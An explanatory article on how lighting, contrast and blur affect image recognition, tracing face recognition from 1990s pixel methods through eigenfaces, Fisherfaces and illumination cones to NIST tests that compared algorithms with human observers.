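# Lighting changes, image filtering and the gap between human and machine recognition of faces and objects

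## What lighting and filtering change in an image

Image recognition is the part of computer vision in which a program names the object or identifies the person in a photograph. Light, camera settings and later editing all change the numbers in the image file without changing the subject, and any such change is an alteration. A system is robust if its accuracy falls little when its images are altered. People are robust to a wide range of alterations, but for much of the field's history programs were not. The human-machine gap is the difference between human and machine accuracy on the same task and the same altered images.

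In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) gave a photograph of a Persian cat to VGG-16, a mid-2010s neural network (a program that uses numerical weights learned from examples). VGG-16 labelled the original correctly, but it labelled the cat a "toy poodle" with a light blur and a "chow-chow" with a little random noise. The label stayed correct when they compressed the file or lowered the contrast. Dodge and Karam did not test people on the picture, but the cat is still easy to recognise with a blur of this size. They also remark that a person could still easily recognise images under heavy noise, where their four networks averaged below 20% accuracy.

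The cat example dates from 2016. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now outperform people on some artificial alterations, so the example shows how an older network could fail rather than how current ones generally behave.

### From a surface to a pixel

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, here ranging from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Each number depends largely on four things. The first is reflectance, the fraction of incoming light that the surface sends back. The second is orientation, because a matte surface catches more light when it faces the lamp squarely than when it is tilted. The third is the lamp's light, which depends on the lamp's strength, distance and colour, and on whether other objects block it. The fourth is exposure, the amount of light that reaches the camera sensor. Photographers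 measure exposure in stops, and each stop doubles or halves the light.

To a first approximation, a pixel's value is the product of the surface's reflectance, the light falling on it and the camera's exposure. If a patch of cheek reflects 40% of the light, faces the lamp and is photographed at an exposure that gives a perfectly white surface a value of 1, its pixel value is 0.40. Turning the cheek 60 degrees away from the lamp halves the light falling on it and lowers the value to 0.20, and closing the lens by one stop lowers it to 0.10. A surface that reflects only 10% of the light would also give 0.10 if it faced the lamp at the original exposure. Because a single pixel cannot distinguish these cases, any recognition system, biological or artificial, has to compare pixels.

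Changes in exposure are the easier kind to undo because they multiply every pixel by the same factor. This preserves the ratios between neighbouring pixels, so a program can rescale the image. This holds only within the sensor's range. Two stops of overexposure would turn surfaces with brightness 0.5 and 0.8 into 2.0 and 3.2, but the file would record both as 1, the maximum, and editing could not recover the difference. In dark areas, sensor noise similarly hides small differences.

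Moving a light source is harder to correct for than changing its brightness. Some surfaces brighten while others darken, and shadows create edges where the object has none. Multiplying every pixel by the same number cannot reverse this, because the correction at each pixel depends on the object's shape, which is often what the system is meant to determine.

A colour pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, and the colour of the light scales each one separately. A grey wall that reads (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in daylight might read (0.6, 0.5, 0.3) under a warm bulb. People unconsciously correct for much of this shift. Cameras also correct for it, but not always accurately.

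In real photographs, these changes tend to occur together. The low-light pictures in *Focus Where It Counts* (2026), which describes an image-captioning system for people with low vision, combine reduced brightness, weaker contrast and a less visible scene. On 50 such pictures from one dataset, the wording of the captions did not get noticeably worse, with a word-overlap score of 0.52, but the score for putting the important objects in the right order fell from 0.60 to 0.53. It is hard to say which of the changes caused the drop. This is one reason experimenters often prefer artificial alterations, which change one thing at a time.

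### Contrast and spatial frequency

Lowering the contrast is the simplest artificial alteration. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, computed it for each pixel as

new value = c × old value + (1 − c) / 2,

where c is the contrast level, from 1 (unchanged) down to 0.01. At c = 0.1, a bright pixel of 0.9 becomes 0.54 and a dark pixel of 0.1 becomes 0.46. Everything moves towards middle grey, and a difference of 0.8 shrinks to 0.08. Darkening, by contrast, moves everything towards black.

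Unlike lighting changes, filters mix each pixel with its neighbours. Their effects are easiest to describe in terms of spatial frequency, which is how finely brightness varies across an image. Fur, print and sharp edges have high spatial frequencies, while the gradual shading across a cheek or a wall has low ones. A low-pass filter blurs the image by removing fine detail. A high-pass filter removes broad shading and keeps detail and edges.

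A row of pixels can show this. The filter here replaces each pixel's value with half that value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. Values run from 0 to 100, and each pattern continues beyond the six pixels shown.

| Pattern | Original | After the blur | Original minus blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine stripes | 20, 80, 20, 80, 20, 80 | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | −30, +30, −30, +30, −30, +30 |
| One edge | 20, 20, 20, 80, 80, 80 | 20, 20, 35, 65, 80, 80 | 0, 0, −15, +15, 0, 0 |

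The blur removes the stripes entirely but keeps the edge at full height, spread over more pixels. Subtracting the blurred row from the original is a high-pass filter. The stripes remain intact in the result, while the edge shows up only where its brightness changes. Photo editors sharpen a picture by adding some of this difference, shown in the last column, back to the original.

Experiments usually use Gaussian blur, which takes a weighted average over a wider neighbourhood, with weights that fall off along a bell curve. The strength of the blur is set by the curve's standard deviation, σ, measured in pixels. The cat was labelled a poodle at σ = 2. Geirhos and colleagues went up to σ = 40, on images only 224 pixels wide. The effect of a given σ depends on the size of the image, since two pixels are a larger share of a small image than of a large one.

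High-pass filtering only partly corrects for uneven light. It reduces shading, which is mostly low in frequency, but the sharp edges of cast shadows pass through the filter.

Wolff and colleagues explain that the optics of the human eye act as a low-pass filter, and that the visual cortex then favours some spatial frequencies over others, shifting towards lower frequencies when a picture appears only briefly. A person and a network given the same file therefore start from slightly different information, because the eye filters out some of the fine detail available to the network.

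### From pixels to a label

A convolutional network is, in large part, a stack of filters like the one in the table, except that training sets the weights. Dodge and Karam describe the basic operation, in which each unit multiplies the values in a small neighbourhood by a set of weights, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function (in their networks, one that turns negative results into zero). The network applies the same weights across the whole image, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge does so wherever the edge lies. Pooling steps then keep only the largest response in each small window, often two by two, and the next layer filters the result again. The last stage turns the final responses into probabilities that sum to one, and the network outputs the label with the highest probability.

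VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, three further layers that combine their output, and 138 million parameters. Its weights were learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the correct label and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

Dodge and Karam inspected VGG-16's responses to an image of a cat. Blur changed the first layer's responses only slightly, but the differences grew through the network and were large by the last convolutional layer. Noise, which is high in frequency, already activated many of the filters in the first layer.

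A vision transformer does without most of the sliding filters. It cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Each layer updates every patch's list with a weighted mixture of information from all the other patches, so distant parts of the image can interact from the first layer. The output is again a score for each label.

An image-language model learns from images paired with text. CLIP, the best-known early example, has one network that converts an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a phrase. It classifies an image by finding the phrase, such as "dog" or "car", whose list is closest to the image's. Wolff and colleagues used this method with 16 category names, averaging across 80 standard phrasings. Other image-language models pass the image's numbers to a language model, which writes an answer.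 Some of these models divide the image into tiles at several scales, and others shrink it to a fixed size. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that models that use tiles may be less affected by blur.

A language model can produce a plausible written answer with little help from the image. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a test of three models on twelve sets of questions under increasing blur. Between 28.7% and 48.1% of answers stayed the same at every level of blur, including the strongest, which made the outlines of objects indistinguishable. On one set of questions about which objects a picture contains, overall accuracy dropped from 92.7% to 56.8%, but 93.3% of the answers that never changed were correct. A correct answer about a blurred picture may therefore not depend on the detail that the blur removed.

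All these systems depend on their training distribution, which is the kinds of images they learned from and how often each kind appeared. An out-of-distribution image is of a kind that was absent or very rare in training. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) found in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* that VGG-16, which had learned from mostly sharp photographs, did poorly on blurred ones until they trained it further on blurred examples. It had done poorly because it lacked those examples, not because its architecture couldn't handle blur.

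It is harder to say whether an image is out-of-distribution for a person. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, point out that people have no finite, controlled training set, only a lifetime of varied experience. That experience includes fog, dusk and smeared glasses but leaves out many of the exact manipulations used in laboratories, so Geirhos and colleagues took human success on those manipulations as evidence that broad robustness is possible in principle.

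### Classifying an object and verifying a face

In classification, a system chooses which of a fixed list of labels fits an image. With 16 equally common labels, guessing is correct 6.25% of the time. In face verification, the system decides whether two images show the same person, and guessing is correct 50% of the time if half the pairs match. A typical modern system converts each face into a list of numbers, measures the distance between the two lists, and answers "same" if the distance is below a threshold. The people in the test need not have appeared in training.

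In classification, lighting can make a system more likely to mislabel an image of a cat. Verification compares two photographs, each with its own lighting. Different lighting can make the system more likely to reject two photographs of the same person, while shared lighting can make it more likely to match two strangers. The threshold sets the balance between these errors, so an accuracy figure for verification is incomplete without it.

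Results on one task do not carry over to another. *AppCon-Bench* (2026) tests recognition of materials rather than objects or faces. People and models choose the sample made of the same material as a reference. The best model slightly outperformed people when the illumination changed, but people did significantly better when the geometry changed.

### What a fair comparison requires

People and networks should get the same images, but in their early experiments Geirhos and colleagues showed people pictures of 256 by 256 pixels and gave the networks only the central 224 by 224. They corrected this in later experiments. They also excluded photographs whose average brightness was far from the norm, about 5% of the eligible pool, because an eye adapted to the screen may struggle with very dark or very bright pictures. This was sensible, but it means that their experiments offer little evidence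 about severe under- or overexposure.

Even when people and algorithms are tested on the same images, the way those images were chosen can bias the comparison. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) re-examined an experiment that had cropped and shrunk photographs to the smallest piece people could recognise. One further reduction lowered human accuracy by 0.71 on average but the algorithms' accuracy by only 0.14, and the earlier researchers inferred that human vision uses features the algorithms lacked. When Funke and colleagues instead chose the crops based on a network's performance, the network's accuracy fell by 0.99, so the reported difference had come from the selection procedure.

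The answer options have to match too. ImageNet separates over a hundred breeds of dog, whereas most people just say "dog", so Geirhos and colleagues gave people 16 everyday categories and added up the network's probabilities within each. Neither people nor the network could decline to answer, but people ran out of time in about 1.9% of trials, which counted as errors. A network never runs out of time and, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes, it doesn't tire. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises the argument of the psychologist Chaz Firestone, who distinguishes performance on a test from the underlying competence for reasons like these.

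Human accuracy depends on viewing time, so the time needs stating, and accuracy figures from experiments with different viewing conditions do not measure the same thing. In *Can Deep Learning Recognize Subtle Human Activities?* (2020), human accuracy rose as the time on screen increased from 50 to 800 milliseconds. For simpler object recognition, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, found that people were already fairly accurate at 100 milliseconds. Geirhos and colleagues allowed 200 milliseconds. In Dodge and Karam (2017), *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, people set their own pace and could consult example pictures as they answered. They spent a median of six seconds on each unaltered validation image.

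Alterations should also be tested at graded strengths, because human recognition fails too once they are strong enough. In Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, people scored over 90% at full contrast but fell to chance at 1% contrast, where the whole picture contains only three or four neighbouring shades of grey. Two of the networks also fell to chance at 1%, but VGG-16 still scored 17.5%. Xu and colleagues re-analysed human answers under 65 combinations of alteration and strength and found accuracy significantly above chance in 54.

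The average gap between human and machine accuracy depends heavily on which strengths of alteration the experimenter picked. People and machines both do well when the alteration is negligible, and both may be guessing when it is extreme, so most of the difference lies in between. Different alterations also have no common unit of strength. For example, there is no standard for how many pixels of blur equal a halving of contrast. Xu and colleagues propose measuring strength by its effect on people. They take the drop in human accuracy from its level on unaltered images, after a logarithmic transformation, and divide that drop by the spread among people on the unaltered images. They then compare alterations that people find about equally hard.

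## 1990 to 2003: lighting as the main obstacle to face recognition

Many face recognition programs of the 1990s compared photographs pixel by pixel, sometimes after a simple filter. They worked well when the lighting stayed the same and often failed when the lamp moved. The cause is the way a matte surface reflects light. Under a single distant lamp of strength 1, each point on the surface follows the formula

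intensity = reflectance × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the light and the surface normal, a line at right angles to the surface. Beyond 90 degrees the point faces away from the lamp, and its intensity is zero. The technical name for a surface that follows this rule is Lambertian.

A patch of skin with a reflectance of 0.8 has an intensity of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 when the light is at 0 degrees and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 when it is at 60 degrees. If the same patch on a second person has a reflectance of 0.7, its intensity with the light at 0 degrees is 0.7. Moving the light therefore changes this pixel by 0.4, four times the 0.1 difference between the two people.

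### Twenty-five faces and two lamps

In *Face Recognition*, Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997) tested whether whole faces behave like this single pixel. They used five photographs of each of 25 men, none with glasses, a beard or a moustache. The first showed the man from the front, with a neutral expression and the lamp on the left. Each of the others changed one thing: the lamp moved to the right, the viewpoint shifted by 34 degrees, the man smiled, or he closed his eyes and opened his mouth. Before each shot, they lined up the man's eyes, nose and axis of symmetry with fixed marks, so a given pixel showed roughly the same part of every face.

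They counted a face as missed if its pictures under the two lamps differed more from each other than one of them did from another man's picture under the same lamp. Comparing raw pixels missed all 25 faces and confused each one with all 24 others, so a few lookalikes could not explain the result. In an earlier version of the study, also titled *Face Recognition*, Moses, Adini and Ullman (1994) had concluded that changes in lighting and viewpoint almost always alter a face's image more than a change of identity does.

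Researchers knew that raw pixel values were sensitive to lighting, and many hoped to solve the problem by processing the image first. Adini and colleagues tried 107 variants of this idea. Some were edge maps, which keep only the places where brightness changes sharply. Others recorded how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next, or used Gabor-like filters, which respond to stripes of a chosen width and orientation, much as some cells in the early visual cortex do. They also took logarithms, which turn the product of reflectance and light into a sum.

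Edges can help in recognizing a face under different lighting because some of them mark changes in reflectance, such as the border between lip and skin, and these stay in place when the light moves. But the edges of shadows and highlights shift with the direction of the light, as do edges on smoothly curved surfaces such as a cheek. An edge map also does not record which side of an edge is brighter, and people find complex objects considerably harder to interpret from contours without this information.

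Most of the 107 variants missed more than half the faces. The best were Gabor-like filters that responded to horizontal features, with a stripe pattern that repeated every 12 to 24 pixels on a face about 170 pixels across. They missed five of the 25 faces (20%) and confused each missed face with about 40% of the others. At the larger scales, filters with other orientations missed over 60%. Adini and colleagues suggest that horizontal filters did better because eyes, eyebrows and mouths are largely horizontal and differ in reflectance from the skin around them. The direction of the lamp's movement may also have mattered. It moved sideways, which should disturb horizontal features less than vertical ones, and moving it up and down might have favoured a different filter.

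A smaller change of light caused far fewer errors. When the lamp moved from the left to the centre instead of all the way to the right, the best variants missed only 8% of faces. However, compensating for light could make smiling faces harder to recognise. Raw pixels missed none of them, whereas one of the horizontal filters missed 34%.

Moses and Ullman proved in 1992 that no function of an image is unaffected by lighting for all possible three-dimensional objects, partly because a pale surface in slanting light can give the same pixel value as a darker one facing the lamp. The proof does not rule out such a function for a narrower class of objects, such as faces. Adini and colleagues did not find one among their 107 variants, and concluded that general-purpose filters were not enough on their own. They recommended adding knowledge about faces in general or about the particular person.

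### How people coped with the same change

People did far better on photographs from the same collection. Adini and colleagues report an experiment by Moses, Edelman and Ullman (1993), who trained people to recognise several individuals and then showed them new pictures of those individuals. When the faces were upright, people correctly identified over 97% of the new pictures across the changes of light and viewpoint. When the faces were upside down in both training and testing, they identified 89% under a new light direction and 85% from a new viewpoint.

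The human and machine figures are not quite comparable, and tests of people and algorithms on the same pairs of photographs came later. People had practised until they recognised the training pictures at high rates, and they had to tell only several individuals apart. A filter had to separate each face from 24 others, and the result counted as a miss if even one of those was a closer match than the right person. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between the filters' miss rate of at least 20% and people's error rate below 3%.

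People found the change of light harder to cope with when the faces were upside down, which suggests that they use something learned from upright faces. If they relied only on filters in the early visual cortex similar to those that did best in the machine test, inversion should make little difference, because turning a picture over leaves its horizontal edges horizontal and the filters should work about as well. Inverted faces are difficult in general, but the experimenters had reduced that problem by first training people to high accuracy.

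Studies of brain damage support the same conclusion. Warrington and Taylor found that patients with damage towards the back of the right hemisphere had severe trouble identifying objects from a new viewpoint, and that changing the light on a face could reveal the same deficit. Weiskrantz found that monkeys with damage to some visual areas beyond the primary visual cortex still recognised objects in pictures they had seen before but had trouble when the size or lighting was new. Adini and colleagues took this as evidence that later stages of vision help to compensate for lighting, though it does not show what those stages compute.

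### Eigenfaces and Fisherfaces

Eigenfaces was a popular method of the period. Sirovich and Kirby described the underlying idea in 1987, and Turk and Pentland named the method in 1991. Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1997), in *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces*, explained why it works poorly when lighting changes.

The method treats an image of n pixels as a point in n-dimensional space, with one dimension per pixel. It subtracts the average training image from every training image and finds the direction in which the results spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction is a list of n numbers that a computer can display as a picture called an eigenface. Keeping perhaps ten eigenfaces reduces each photograph to ten coordinates. The method gives a new photograph the name of the person in the training photograph with the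 closest coordinates.

This calculation doesn't use the names of the people in the training set, so it finds spread of any kind, including the spread among pictures of one person under different lamps. To see the consequence, suppose a face has only two pixels, one for each cheek. The cheeks face directions 60 degrees apart, so a lamp that shines straight at one strikes the other at 60 degrees from head-on. Person A has a reflectance of 0.8 and person B has 0.7.

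| Image | Left cheek | Right cheek | Left minus right | Left plus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lamp on the left | 0.80 | 0.40 | +0.40 | 1.20 |
| A, lamp on the right | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 1.20 |
| B, lamp on the left | 0.70 | 0.35 | +0.35 | 1.05 |
| B, lamp on the right | 0.35 | 0.70 | −0.35 | 1.05 |

The variance of "left minus right" is 25 times that of "left plus right", so "left minus right" would be the first eigenface. It varies mostly with the lamp's position. A lit from the left is 0.05 away from B lit from the left in this direction but 0.80 away from A lit from the right, so a program that kept only this eigenface would confuse the two people. "Left plus right" would be the second eigenface, although it separates A from B perfectly under both lamps.

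An obvious remedy is to discard the first few eigenfaces. Belhumeur and colleagues found that discarding the first three reduced errors, but warned that in real photographs these eigenfaces are unlikely to capture only variation in lighting, so discarding them would also remove some information about identity.

Their own method, Fisherfaces, uses the names. It builds on a technique that the statistician Ronald Fisher developed in 1936 for classifying biological specimens. For a direction w, it computes

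J(w) = (spread between people along w) / (spread within each person's pictures along w)

and chooses the directions with the largest ratios. In the two-pixel example, "left minus right" has a ratio of zero because both people average zero along it. "Left plus right" has an unlimited ratio because neither person's value changes with the lamp. With real photographs, the number of pixels usually far exceeds the number of training images, so there are always directions along which the second spread is zero and the ratio breaks down. Belhumeur and colleagues avoid this by first shrinking the images with the eigenface calculation and only then applying Fisher's ratio. For c people, this leaves at most c − 1 directions.

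They tested the methods on 330 photographs of five people from a Harvard collection, in which the lamp's position varied in 15-degree steps. They trained on pictures with the lamp within 15 degrees of the camera axis and tested on pictures with the lamp at 45 degrees. Fisherfaces misidentified 4.6% of these, compared with 41.5% for ten eigenfaces and 27.7% for ten eigenfaces chosen after discarding the first three.

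A second collection showed 16 people and added variation in glasses and facial expressions. On closely cropped faces, the error rate was 7.3% for Fisherfaces and 24.4% for ordinary eigenfaces. Including the outline of the head cut the Fisherface error to 0.6%, but Belhumeur and colleagues thought the results on these wider pictures would have been much worse if hairstyles or backgrounds had varied.

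Fisherfaces have to learn from examples how lighting changes a face. Belhumeur and colleagues left open whether the method would work on large databases, or when some people appear under only one kind of light. The second question matters in practice because an identity document usually has only one photograph.

### Illumination cones and nine dimensions

A more direct method uses the matte-surface formula, in which three numbers describe the direction and strength of a distant lamp and the intensity of each lit pixel is a weighted sum of them. Any picture of a matte face without shadows is therefore a weighted sum of three basis images, which a program can work out from three photographs under different lamps. To recognise a new photograph, the program finds the closest weighted sum of each known person's basis images and picks the person whose sum differs least from the photograph. Belhumeur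 and colleagues called this the linear subspace method. It misidentified 9.2% of the Harvard pictures with the lamp at 45 degrees, about twice the Fisherface error.

This method cannot represent shadows. In an attached shadow, where the surface faces away from the lamp, the weighted sum is negative but the actual intensity is zero. A cast shadow falls where another part of the face, such as the nose, blocks the light.

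Georghiades, Belhumeur and Kriegman, in *From Few to Many* (2001), dealt with both kinds by using a property of light that holds even with shadows. A picture taken with two lamps on is the sum of the pictures taken with each lamp alone, and making a lamp brighter multiplies its picture by a constant. The set of all possible pictures of a face in one pose therefore contains every sum and every positive multiple of its members. This makes the set a convex cone, called the face's illumination cone.

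Nobody can photograph a person under every possible light, so the program builds an approximate cone from a few pictures:

1. It starts from seven frontal photographs with the lamp within 12 degrees of the camera axis. It does not need to know the lamp's exact positions.
2. It sets aside shadowed and overexposed pixels and estimates the face's reflectance and shape from the rest. Several shapes fit the same photographs equally well, so it uses facts about faces to choose among them, such as their left-right symmetry.
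3. It renders the face under 121 lamp positions, tracing rays to find where cast shadows fall.
4. It compares a new photograph with each person's cone and chooses the nearest.

To test this, Georghiades and colleagues built the Yale Face Database B using a dome of 64 computer-controlled flashes. They could photograph a pose under each of the 64 flashes in about two seconds, which left little time for the expression to change. Their experiments used 4,050 images of ten people in nine poses under 45 lighting conditions. The table gives the error rates for frontal faces, next to the Harvard results. In both tests, the methods were trained on images lit from near the front.

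| Method | Harvard, lamp at 45° | Yale B, lamp at up to 77° |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest training image | 33.9% | 73.6% |
| Eigenfaces | 41.5% | 75.7% |
| Eigenfaces without the first three | 27.7% | 66.4% |
| Linear subspace | 9.2% | 15.0% |
| Fisherfaces | 4.6% | not tested |
| Cones with attached shadows only | not tested | 8.6% |
| Cones with cast shadows too | not tested | 0.0% |

The two columns come from different people and different lamp angles, so results can be compared only within a column. In the Yale column, adding cast shadows to the model cut the error rate from 8.6% to zero, which shows how much they matter under oblique light. An extended version of the method that also handled changes of pose had an error rate of 3.4% overall and 12.6% when the face was turned 24 degrees and the light was most oblique.

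These figures are impressive for a program given only seven similar photographs of each person, but it had only ten people to distinguish. The researchers had also cropped the images by hand and did not try to handle changes of expression, ageing, beards or glasses. The pose version took about 25 seconds to identify one image on a computer of the time.

Comparing a photograph with a full cone is slow, because the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of rendered images. Georghiades and colleagues found that mixtures of 11 basis images captured over 99% of the variation in the 121 renderings. When they used these mixtures instead of the full cone, the method still made no errors on the frontal pictures.

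Basri and Jacobs published a mathematical explanation in 2003. A matte patch collects light from the whole half of its surroundings that it faces, weighted by the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and the surface normal. This averaging acts as a low-pass filter, so fine detail in the lighting has little effect on the patch's brightness. To make this exact, Basri and Jacobs described the light with spherical harmonics, a series of patterns on a sphere that run from coarse to fine. Degree 0, the coarsest level, has one pattern, uniform light. Degree 1 has three, which are gradients along the three directions of space, and degree 2 has five. The averaging removes most of what lies beyond degree 2, leaving 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 patterns. *Nine Points of Light* describes the result as a nine-dimensional subspace that accurately approximates the illumination cone of a convex Lambertian surface.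 Nine basis images are therefore enough to reproduce the surface's appearance approximately under any distant lighting.

A face is neither convex nor perfectly Lambertian. No part of a convex object can shade another, but a nose can shade a cheek. Whether a point lies in a cast shadow depends on the shape of the rest of the face as well as the slope of the skin at that point. The shadow can also have a sharp edge, which nine smooth patterns blur. *Nine Points of Light* notes that a low-dimensional approximation still works well with cast shadows but needs slightly more dimensions.

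Shiny skin does not follow the cosine rule. Oil and water on the skin reflect some light much as a mirror does, so a highlight moves when the camera moves, even if the lamp stays still. Skin is almost matte when light strikes it nearly head-on but scatters light strongly forwards at grazing angles. Based on their results, Georghiades and colleagues considered the matte assumption a good approximation for faces, but they expected other kinds of object to need a more complex model of reflection.

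### Indoor and outdoor results in the 2002 vendor test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a much larger test of commercial systems, the Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002. Ten companies took part, according to the website Cover Pages, and the largest experiment used 121,589 images of 37,437 people. The images came from the State Department's archive of Mexican visa applications.

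In indoor face verification, the best system accepted 90% of genuine matches while letting through 1% of impostors, up from 80% in the 2000 test. NIST got about the same result on two indoor collections with different lighting, and concluded that normal changes in indoor light did not significantly affect the top systems. This is consistent with the findings of Adini and colleagues, who moved a single lamp from one side of the face to the other, a larger change than ordinary rooms usually produce.

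At the same rate of false acceptances, the best systems accepted only 50% of genuine matches outdoors, compared with about 90% indoors. Sunlight is a likely cause, since it is strongly directional and casts hard shadows. But outdoor pictures can also differ in background and expression, and these overall figures do not separate the causes. The full report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003), found that three-dimensional morphable models improved performance. Such a model is an adjustable face shape that a program fits to a photograph and can then redraw from another angle. Like the illumination cone, it supplies information about faces that a single photograph lacks.

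## 2004 to 2018: face algorithms tested against people

The 2002 vendor test compared face recognition systems only with each other. Researchers and the public generally assumed that people were much better at the task, but almost nobody had tested people and algorithms on the same photographs. This mattered because people still did most face matching for security, so even an algorithm with a poor score might be an improvement on the guard it replaced. In *Face Recognition Algorithms Surpass Humans*, O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues (2007) ran one of the first direct comparisons. They tested changes in lighting, which were known to be hard for both people and algorithms.

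### The Grand Challenge lighting experiment

The photographs and algorithms came from the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a US government competition that began in 2004. Companies and universities ran their own algorithms on a common set of images and sent the results to NIST. The goal was for algorithms to reject only 2% of genuine matches under controlled lighting, down from 20%, while accepting only 0.1% of mismatched pairs.

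The hardest experiment compared 16,028 target images taken under controlled lighting, as in a passport photograph, with 8,014 probe images taken under uncontrolled lighting, for example in a corridor. Each algorithm gave a similarity score to every possible pair, about 128 million, of which 0.32% showed the same person.

When both pictures had controlled lighting, the median algorithm accepted 91% of genuine pairs at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%. When one picture had uncontrolled lighting, the median was 42%. Seventeen algorithms entered the first experiment and only seven entered the second, but the drop is probably too large to be explained by the difference in groups. Even a false acceptance rate of 0.1% produces many errors when there are so many mismatched pairs. Among 128 million of them, it allows about 128,000 false matches, while 42% of the genuine pairs is about 171,000, so more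 than four in ten accepted pairs would be wrong.

### Selecting pairs that people could judge

O'Toole and colleagues took a sample of the 128 million pairs, since there were too many for people to look at. They kept only white faces and paired faces of the same sex, so that neither people nor algorithms could tell two faces apart by race or sex. They then used an eigenface program, already outdated by then, to sort the pairs by difficulty.

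A pair of photographs showing one person was "difficult" if its similarity score was more than two standard deviations below the average for such pairs, meaning the photographs looked very different, and "easy" if the score was more than two standard deviations above it. For pairs showing two people the rule was reversed, so the difficult pairs were lookalikes. The experiment therefore tested only the extremes, each of which would contain about 2% of the pairs of its type if the scores followed a bell curve.

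Ninety-one students at the University of Texas at Dallas took part, in three versions of the test:

- Twenty-two students judged 120 pairs of men with no time limit.
- Forty-nine students judged 240 pairs, half of men and half of women, and saw each pair for two seconds.
- Twenty students judged the same kind of set but saw each pair for half a second.

The students did no better with unlimited time than with two seconds, but clearly worse with half a second. They also did better on the easy pairs in every version, so the old eigenface program could predict which pairs people would find hard. O'Toole and colleagues used the two-second version for the comparison with algorithms because they thought two seconds was realistic for many security jobs.

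### From ratings to an accuracy curve

The students rated each pair from 1 (sure they are the same person) to 5 (sure they are not), with 3 for "don't know", instead of just answering "same" or "different". A cautious person, like an algorithm with a strict threshold, accepts fewer impostors but rejects more genuine pairs. Ratings make it possible to separate this caution from accuracy.

Suppose a student rates 100 pairs of face images that show the same person and 100 pairs that show different people. The answers in the table are made up, and the cut-off for "same" moves one step at a time.

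| Ratings counted as "same" | Genuine pairs accepted | Mismatched pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 40% | 5% |
| 1 and 2 | 70% | 20% |
| 1 to 3 | 80% | 30% |
| 1 to 4 | 95% | 60% |

Plotting the second column against the third gives a receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve. Moving the threshold through an algorithm's similarity scores produces its curve in the same way. If one curve lies above another, the observer with the higher curve accepts more genuine pairs at every rate of false acceptances.

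The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes this in one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen genuine pair gets a rating closer to "same" than a randomly chosen mismatched pair does, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The made-up student has an AUC of 0.82.

### Three of seven, and six of seven

On the difficult pairs, three of the seven algorithms, from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, Carnegie Mellon University and the company Viisage, were more accurate than the students, and the other four were less accurate. On the easy pairs, six algorithms beat the students, and the seventh did so only at low false acceptance rates. The students' accuracy did not change during the session, so tiredness does not explain their scores.

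The result for easy pairs is weaker evidence than the result for difficult pairs. An eigenface program had picked the easy pairs, so comparing pixels already gave the right answer for them, and other programs would probably find them easy too. O'Toole and colleagues suggest that the lighting in these pairs may hardly have differed. The difficult pairs were selected to be hard for a program that compares pixels, and three algorithms still did better than people on them.

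Why they did so is less clear. The New Jersey and Carnegie Mellon algorithms were both trained on several photographs of each of a set of other people, and may have learned from them how a face varies as the light changes. O'Toole and colleagues suggested this but did not test it.

Every pair in the experiment combined controlled with uncontrolled lighting, so there is no human score for pairs with matching light. The experiment therefore shows how accurate people were across a change of lighting, but not how much the change reduced their accuracy, which matters for robustness.

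### The 2006 vendor test

NIST's next vendor test was its first to compare algorithms with people. *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results* (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues, 2009) describes a stricter procedure than the Grand Challenge's. Developers handed over finished programs, and NIST ran them on its own servers with photographs of people the developers had never seen.

The algorithms had improved a great deal. In January 2005, the best result reported for the Grand Challenge lighting experiment was a rejection rate of 24% for genuine pairs, at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%. In the vendor test, the best median figures were 11% on photographs from the University of Notre Dame and 13% on photographs from Sandia National Laboratories. But the best figure with controlled lighting in both pictures was 0.8%, so the rejection rate was still about fourteen times as high with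 uncontrolled lighting. The uncontrolled Notre Dame photographs also gave the algorithms less detail to work with, because the eyes were on average only 190 pixels apart, compared with 400 under controlled light.

For the human comparison, 26 students judged 80 of the Sandia pairs, again for two seconds each and on the same five-point scale. This time NIST's team chose pairs of moderate difficulty, which three to five of eight algorithms had got wrong.

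An algorithm from Tsinghua University did better than the students. Algorithms from Viisage and the Samsung institute SAIT did about as well as the students at every threshold. At a false acceptance rate of 5%, six of the seven algorithms did as well as the students or better.

If this way of choosing pairs favored either side, it was probably the students. It ensured that many algorithms would fail on the chosen pairs but did not require that people fail on them too, much as in the experiment with cropped photographs that Funke and colleagues re-examined. On the other hand, the students' answers could not be measured at a false acceptance rate below 5%, because they accepted one in twenty mismatched pairs even when only "sure they are the same person" counted as a match. The vendor test normally compared systems at 0.1%, and the human data cannot show whether students or algorithms would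 do better at that rate.

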